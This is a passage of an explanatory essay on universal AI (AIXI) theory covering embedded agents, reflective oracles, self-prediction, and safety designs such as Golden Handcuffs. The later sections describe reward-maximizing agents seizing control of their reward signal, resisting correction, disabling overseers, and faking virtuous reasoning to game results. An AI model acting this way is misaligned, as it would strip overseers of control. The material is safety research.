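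One defense of ordinary AIXI also does not work for joint AIXI. Paul Christiano argued in 2011 that AIXI would discover that the physics of its computer explains its actions, and would conclude that its choices make no difference. Wyeth replies that AIXI receives its actions as free inputs, so no physical explanation of them could be simpler than taking them as given. Joint AIXI can't take its actions as given, because it has to explain them along with everything else.

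Researchers usually assumed that such an agent would fail. Choosing the best action requires a harder computation than any hypothesis in the mixture can perform. The actions therefore come from a process that none of the hypotheses describes, and the usual learning guarantees no longer apply. To address this, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their test case is an environment that echoes the agent's last action, which is either 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns this quickly because the echo program has a fixed starting weight and never makes a mistake. For joint AIXI, there is an infinite sequence of actions on which the predicted probability of the correct echo falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often, so the probability of the whole run of correct echoes shrinks to zero.

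Wyeth and Hutter derived this from a 2011 paper by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which also gave them a positive result. The universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned at each step because some programs never produce another symbol. Normalizing it means dividing the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their total, so that they add up to 1. With this change, joint AIXI's predictor learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Together, the two results show that in the long run the missing probability stays on the possibility that the record will stop, rather than going to the wrong echo.

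The negative result does not show that joint AIXI would cause this failure itself. The failure requires an uncomputable sequence, which the adversary picks to defeat the predictor, whereas joint AIXI picks actions to earn reward and may never produce such a sequence. The positive result is also limited, because good predictions do not ensure good choices and the theorem excludes environments with any randomness. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the theorem extends to such environments but leave the question open.

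### How fast would it learn?

The positive result depended on a proof that the 2011 paper cited only as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version, and in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* they gave their own proof, with the first rates of convergence.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider sequences of bits in which a computable rule fixes some bits and an adversary may pick the rest. The error at a fixed bit is the probability that the normalized universal distribution gives to the wrong value. They prove that the squares of these errors have a finite sum. For some rules, however, the sum of the errors themselves can exceed any limit on long enough sequences, though it grows no faster than roughly the square of the logarithm of the length. The series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also has both properties, since its squares add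 up to about 1.64 while the sum of its terms grows without limit.

Because the sum of squared errors is finite, errors above any given size eventually stop, though this may take a very long time. For a rule whose program has $k$ bits, the bound on the sum is of order $k^4\cdot 4^k$, or about $10^{68}$ when $k$ is 100, ignoring constants. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the bound has to be this large. If each predicted bit depends only on the latest input, and the rule runs within a fixed time limit, the bound drops to order $k^3\log^4 k$, or about two billion for the same $k$.

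These theorems concern sequences, so applying them to joint AIXI is an inference. If it holds, a normalized joint AIXI has the same rates in deterministic environments. The faster bound applies to the echo, and the slower one generally applies to environments with memory. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also note that the plain sum of errors in such input-and-label problems stays bounded if the predictor uses "online" probability, a variant used in reinforcement learning. Online probability treats the freely chosen bits as inputs, much as ordinary AIXI treats its actions. On this reading, an agent that predicts its own actions has a weaker guarantee of learning its environment well.

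Many distributions count as universal, and they agree only up to a constant factor. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the echo counterexample holds for some of them but not all. If so, joint AIXI's failure to learn the echo depends partly on an arbitrary choice of distribution, and is weaker evidence about embeddedness than it first appears.

### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

Adding joint AIXI's policy to its list of hypotheses would not solve the problem, because the longer list has a new best policy that is also missing from it. The agent needs a class of hypotheses that contains the best agents for that class.

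A reflective oracle makes such a class possible. It is a hypothetical device that programs can query about other programs, including ones that use the same oracle. Each query is whether a program's probability of producing a certain output is above or below some number $p$. For programs that always finish, the oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, when it may answer at random. For programs that might run forever, its answers also divide the probability of never finishing among the possible outputs.

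The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output A than B, and then output whichever letter the oracle calls less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs each letter half the time, and the oracle has made no mistake.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, apply reflective oracles to a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in game theory in 1993. A player who reasons by Bayes' rule learns to predict its rivals if its starting beliefs give some weight to their actual strategies, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because the rivals are also forming beliefs about the player. Wyeth and colleagues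 prove that the class of all strategies that programs can compute with access to one reflective oracle contains every computable strategy, along with best strategies for players whose beliefs range over the class.

They then prove that when such players repeat a known game forever, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small margin by switching strategy. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time.

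If the players do not know the game, or even that other players exist, Bayesian planning may explore too little. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. With this method, the probability that each player is within a small margin of its best response tends to 1.

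With a reflective oracle, an embedded agent's hypotheses can include the process behind its own actions, so nobody has to treat those actions as an adversary's. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, which makes the agent limit-computable too, unlike the original AIXI.

The convergence proofs assume that all players use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers about programs that run forever. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for separate agents. They find it more sensible for one agent that models both itself and its world.

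### Replacing planning with self-prediction

Self-AIXI, the self-predicting agent of Catt and colleagues, keeps one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and a second over policies, $\zeta$ (zeta). It updates the second on its own past actions. At each step it chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

where $Q$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's long chain of maximizations shrinks to one. In experiments on five environments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three and equally well in two.

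An agent that relies on predictions about itself can fail to explore because it predicts that it won't use what it learns. In the earlier three-round choice, left always gives a reward of 1, while right gives 0 in environment A (weight 0.8) and 3 in environment B (weight 0.2). If Self-AIXI predicts that it will use what it learns, going right first is worth 3.4, against 3 for going left, and it explores as AIXI would. If it predicts that it will go left in later rounds whatever happens, going right first is worth only 0.6 + 1 + 1 = 2.6, so it goes left in every round, as it predicted.

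Catt and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, after the agent departs from its usual behavior, it must not fall short of the best policy by much more than it does on its usual path. They conjecture that Self-AIXI normally meets this condition. They also assume that Self-AIXI's mixture includes its own policy, but they do not construct a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a class using a reflective oracle. But they report that nobody has shown the sensible off-policy condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments, so the proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI is still incomplete.

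Self-AIXI's starting beliefs about itself and about the world are independent, so it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the world. In 2025 Wyeth proposed an agent without this separation. It combines joint AIXI's single distribution with a reflective oracle, and can treat its actions as evidence while still having its own policy among its hypotheses. Wyeth also meant the agent to cope with tampering, which the earlier work on anvils had handled separately. According to the post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth*, Wyeth had been drawing on the grain-of-truth results before they were public.

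### Cooperation between similar agents

A Google team that included Hutter independently reached a similar design. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent itself. The team uses these agents to study cooperation.

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of one program each decide whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Defecting scores 1 point more whatever the twin does, so an agent that follows causal decision theory defects. An embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence about its twin's. If it believes that the twin will match its choice with probability $p$, its expected score is $2p$ from cooperating and $p+3(1-p)=3-2p$ from defecting, so it cooperates when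 $p$ is above 3/4.

This can happen without the agents reading each other's code, because a preference for short programs favors universes with similar agents. A program can reuse one agent's description for the next. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 2,000, while two copies take little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This weakens Wyeth's reply that code-reading adversaries are rare, because similarity can matter without any code-reading, and AI systems built from the same base model are already similar.

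Cooperation is not guaranteed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under the grain-of-truth assumption, agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Experience corrects only beliefs about what actually happens, so an agent that expects its twin to defect whatever it does will defect too, and will never see what would have happened if it had cooperated. Further conditions are needed for the agents to converge to an equilibrium that reflects their true similarity.

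To secure the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle, and prove that it exists. It can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor.

The idealized agents in all these repairs still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of the version with reflective oracles, and a serious one, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement. An agent that can already calculate everything has no use for a faster processor. It also never has to decide whether a calculation is worth running, as Rob does in the game with the heat detector. Limit-computable oracles do not solve this problem, because an agent with a deadline cannot tell whether the oracle's answers have settled.

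## What does AIXI research offer for making powerful agents safe?

Repairing how AIXI models itself does not make it safe, because the repaired versions still pursue reward. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (May 2026; RL stands for reinforcement learning), Wyeth looks for a single reason why most proposals for controlling such agents fail, and suggests that an agent has to be competent before it can learn what people want, but a competent agent can interfere with attempts to correct it.

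### Why correction gets harder

Nobody can write a formula that picks out one particular human being, let alone that person's preferences. Identifying the person indirectly is risky, because a machine built to obey whoever controls a certain terminal, for example, could seize the terminal and obey itself. So the machine has to learn who the person is and what they want. Networks can learn to recognize cats from pictures without a formula for a cat, but no fixed set of examples reveals all of people's preferences, because people want different things in different circumstances. Wyeth argues that a learner must try things and observe the results, which already takes competence.

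Engineers usually cope with unreliable learning by deploying a system, watching it go wrong and fixing it. This works as long as people can clean up the damage and the system doesn't resist being fixed, but a superintelligent agent might resist. Wyeth expects developers to select AI systems for survival instincts comparable to human pain and disgust. Those instincts would not stop an agent from disabling its overseers, because doing so would be disastrous for them but not for the agent.

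Language models are a partial counterexample to Wyeth's argument, since they learn from text much of what humans want before they can act on it. The argument still holds if an agent must be competent before it can come to care about what humans want, but Wyeth claims only that this may be so. The post contains no theorem. Wyeth would like an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety but leaves it to future work.

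Feedback richer than a reward number might help make agents safer. Researchers could try to read an agent's plans, or reward good reasoning steps as well as good results. Wyeth objects that a competent agent with the wrong goal benefits from being hard to read. Rewarding steps and results together could also teach an agent to produce reasoning that looks virtuous but still games the results. Even so, Wyeth thinks agent-foundations researchers, Wyeth included, may have dismissed rewards for reasoning too quickly.

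### Why a reward maximizer would take control of its reward

The best-known argument for expecting interference comes from Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). In its example, a box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. One is that its reward is the number on the box, and the other is that its reward is the number in front of the camera. The agent can test them by holding a card marked "1" in front of the lens. The reward goes to 1 because the second hypothesis is true. The agent then gets the most reward by keeping control of the camera and stopping anyone who might take it back.

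The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as a person and plans sensibly under uncertainty, which includes seeing the value of an experiment. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended, and that it would lose little by running the experiment. The agent's actions must be varied enough to make a successful takeover possible, and it must be able to beat the people who try to prevent one. A designer can therefore try to block the conclusion by making one of these assumptions false, for example by limiting the agent's actions or giving it a bias against untested schemes.

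In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tom Everitt and colleagues make the related point that an agent may gain by altering the program that computes its reward. They compare this to the 1954 experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' pleasure centers through electrodes.

A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement thinks developers use reward as a signal rather than as the goal, and finds the 2022 argument unsurprising for agents that ignore what the signal means. Cohen and colleagues also apply the argument to assistance games, in which the machine tries to learn what a person wants. The commenter objects that they take the machine's learning ability to its theoretical limit but keep the person's signals as crude as possible. Humans know that everything they see passes through their eyes, and they still learn what other people want. This is a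 fair challenge to the assumption about bias, because a learner that starts with a good model of people might favor the intended hypothesis.

### When caution comes from a bad prior

AIXI can also explore too little. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The agent has never tried the alternative, and assigns probability 0.1 to it leading to a reward of 1 forever and 0.9 to it leading to 0 forever. The expected reward per step is 0.5 for the safe action and 0.1 for the alternative, so the agent always takes the safe action. If the alternative would have given 1 forever, the agent gets only half the available reward. Taking the safe action never corrects the agent's probabilities, because both hypotheses predict the same results for that action.

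The agent doesn't try the risky action because a bad result would trap it. If a bad result instead lost it only one step's reward, and it could then return to the safe action, trying the risky action once with $n$ steps left would give an expected total reward of $0.1n+0.9\times0.5(n-1)$. That is more than the $0.5n$ from always taking the safe action whenever $n$ is above 9.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that a badly chosen programming language can keep AIXI following almost any computable policy, even a poor one. Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives 0 reward forever after the first departure. If this environment has ten times the weight of all the others combined, departing is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per step, so AIXI never departs while it expects the policy to bring more than 0.1 per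 step. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it could stick to a policy that gets a third of the bits right, although random guessing gets half. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but in this example a program from the original language needs only about four extra bits to run in the bad one.

Forcing the agent to explore does not solve the problem. Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter showed in 2021 that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

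Wyeth considers AIXI's caution reasonable. Any starting belief encodes some knowledge, and an agent can't tell whether an untried action is fatal without trying it. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and people can correct its other beliefs by supplying a suitable record of actions and results instead of letting it explore. In the example, a record of the alternative giving a reward of 1 would be enough. The agent's success then depends on the people who supply the record.

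Christiano's malign-prior argument describes how a bad prior might arise without anyone choosing a strange language. The universal distribution weighs programs by length and ignores how long they run, so it gives weight to short programs that simulate universes in which civilizations evolve. Such a civilization might guess that someone elsewhere predicts with the universal distribution. It could run simulations that match the predictor's data until an important moment, then diverge to suit its own aims.

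Wyeth first objected that different simulators would push predictions in different directions, and that every uneventful observation counts against all of them. A commenter answered that simulators could keep restarting from the predictor's latest data, and that one civilization could run a trillion simulations. Running more simulations doesn't help by itself, because singling out one among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cuts its weight about a trillionfold. The argument therefore depends on whether simulations are easier to locate than the real world, which nobody has proved or disproved. Wyeth now finds the argument plausible, but considers it a needlessly complicated example of a bad prior that prevents exploration.

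### Using fear of the unknown

The threat that keeps AIXI following a poor policy can also keep it following a safe one. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent that is averse to novelty and leaves exploration to mentors, which may be human operators or trusted AI policies.

The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. Ebtekar and Cohen define value as

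$$V=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value and $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts values on the same scale as rewards, so a constant reward of 0.9 has a value of 0.9.

Let $L$ be 999, and suppose the agent receives a steady reward of 0.9. A new scheme would give it −999 forever with probability $p$, and 1 forever otherwise. The scheme's expected value is $(1-p)-999p=1-1000p$. The agent rejects it if $p$ is above 1 in 10,000, because the possible gain is only 0.1 and the possible loss is 999.9.

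If the best available plan has a value of −1 or less (in this example, if $p$ is at least 0.002), the agent lets a mentor choose the action. It also does this at random, less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

The safety proof explains why new events seem dangerous to this agent. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened and that a program can recognize from the agent's record. One of the agent's hypotheses is a world that behaves normally until $E$ occurs and then pays $-L$ forever. Until then it predicts exactly what the normal world does, so experience gives no evidence against it. Its weight depends mostly on $K(E)$, the length of the shortest program that recognizes $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

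$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own optimizing never causes $E$ before a mentor does. If $K(E)+C$ is 30 bits, $L$ has to be about a billion, and each further bit doubles it. The protection weakens as an event becomes familiar. With $L$ a thousand times the minimum, the theorem reserves the first 36 occurrences for causes other than the optimizer.

This is stronger than a list of forbidden actions because designers don't have to think of $E$ in advance. The mixture already contains every short program that could detect it. Mentors don't have to recognize every catastrophe either, as long as they know something safe to do. But the theorem protects against a catastrophe only if a short program can detect it in the agent's record. It's easy to detect the first use of a new command, but much harder to detect that people have gradually lost control.

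A second theorem concerns performance. Over the first $T$ steps, the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on roughly $T^{2/3}$ of them at most, apart from constants and a slightly larger exponent. The share of bad steps therefore shrinks toward zero. The random handovers also become rare, but slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$, which means the agent plans about 100 steps ahead, the schedule in the theorem gives these figures:

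| Step | Chance of a random handover | Length of a mentor's turn | Approximate share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

Handovers for safety are in addition to these. Their expected total is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$, where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true environment. With $L=999$ and a weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit is about 6.9 million steps. With $L$ at a billion, it is about 7 trillion. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer steps, but protecting against more complicated events does require more.

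Both theorems are about an agent that nobody can compute. The performance theorem also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and never gives a negative reward. The safety theorem rules out a catastrophe only if the mentors never cause one themselves, even when they take over in situations that other policies created.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge two further problems. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor could be unable to stop. The design improves on one that Cohen and Hutter published in 2020, which had a single mentor, a more complicated rule for consulting it and no guaranteed rate of learning. Both designs try to keep an agent from doing irreversible harm, but neither teaches it what people want. Preventing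 such harm is the part of Wyeth's problem where the theory has made the most progress.

### Goals other than reward

If reward maximizers tend to seize control of their reward, designers might give the agent another goal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible history. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that the distant future makes little difference to utility. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once, for a prize of $1-1/t$ at step $t$, it always gets more by waiting another step, but gets nothing if it never presses.

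A general utility function also requires interpreting the probability that AIXI's mixture leaves unassigned when programs stop producing output. The usual interpretation is that this missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, so the designer must assign a utility to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. They then use the Choquet integral to evaluate each policy under the worst way of assigning the missing probability.

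The two readings can lead to different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If it means only that the agent doesn't know what follows, and every reward must be 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

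The two readings give the same values if 0 is a possible reward and none is negative, because the worst continuation then has a total reward of 0. They can differ if some rewards are negative. An agent that expects only negative rewards would prefer a death that counts as 0, and Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter described such suicidal agents in 2016. The Choquet version has a technical advantage, since a program can approach its values from below under broad conditions. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they know of no strong argument that missing probability tracks the risk of death.

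Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this mathematics could offer another way to obtain Golden Handcuffs, by keeping all modeled rewards between 0 and 1 and counting any missing reward as $-L$. Replacing reward with a utility function lets designers specify a better goal, but they still have to know what that goal should be. The function also depends only on the agent's actions and percepts, so an agent could satisfy many such goals by controlling what its camera sees.

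### Does AIXI assume away inner alignment?

AIXI's designers write its goal into its definition, whereas developers train a network and hope that it acquires the goal they rewarded. A commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* therefore objects that the theory does not address inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues its training objective or something else. The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes the related point that "reward is not the optimization target", meaning that training uses reward to shape a system's behavior, but the resulting system need not value reward.

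Wyeth replies that something similar can happen with AIXI, which has to learn what produces its rewards. If it gives too much weight to a hostile or mistaken hypothesis, it may keep believing that its rewards come from a strange source and act as if it had learned the wrong goal. But it still maximizes expected reward, so better evidence could change its behavior. A network that pursues something other than reward might not change its behavior even if it understood its reward perfectly.

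Wyeth takes that possibility seriously and describes three ways it could happen. A system might behave differently once deployment no longer resembles training. It might stop caring about reward after reflecting on its own nature. Or it might have always valued a substitute that matched reward until circumstances changed. Conversations with Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the second and especially the third. Wyeth asks why a new calendar year would break a system's goal without also breaking its abilities.

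One answer is that abilities such as planning and prediction are useful for almost any goal, including a wrong one, so the same change could expose a bad goal without harming those abilities. Training also corrects poor predictions directly, but it can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same rewarded behavior. Wyeth admits to still being confused about this, and does not think developers should act as if the problem didn't exist.

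A commenter in the same discussion, apparently Cohen, replies that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework. The commenter doubts that highly advanced agents will have the problem but thinks the theory is compatible with it. This answers the charge that the theory cannot express the problem, but it doesn't show that training will avoid it. Wyeth's other defense is that AIXI safety research deals with dangers that remain even if a system does pursue reward. In *The hard core of alignment*, Wyeth adds that an equally capable system with some stranger goal gives no more reason for hope. This is true, but the Golden Handcuffs theorems assume an agent that fears a reward of $-L$, so they don't apply to one that doesn't care about reward.

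### Carrying the designs over to language models

Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They write that developers will need to test whether some value of $L$ makes an agent both safe and useful. In its July 2026 announcement, AIXI Labs does not report results on language models either, but it promises more empirical work from its next round of fellowships. One of its plans, MC-AIXI-LLM, adapts a 2011 method that approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures. In a commenter's outline of the idea, a language model would propose the actions to consider and write the programs that compute reward. The laboratory does not plan to use reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would if anything advise against it.

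The closest published experiment to a test of a Golden Handcuffs agent is in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, 2025), which examines how a common safeguard can fail. The safeguard penalizes a system for straying from a model that imitates trusted behavior. The paper uses algorithmic information theory to show that this can fail for an advanced agent when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor. In unfamiliar situations, such a predictor is uncertain what the trusted person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Cohen and his colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found behavior that made the theoretical failure plausible in practice, although current systems were too weak to show it exactly.

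The safety proof for Golden Handcuffs depends on the agent giving some weight to a very large number of unlikely disasters. Li and Teng's result implies that ordinary training would hardly penalize a network for ignoring them, so engineers building a language-model version would have to deliberately train it to be pessimistic in this way. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a 2025 method for training pessimistic reward models as a sign that this is possible, but its developers designed it for a different setting.
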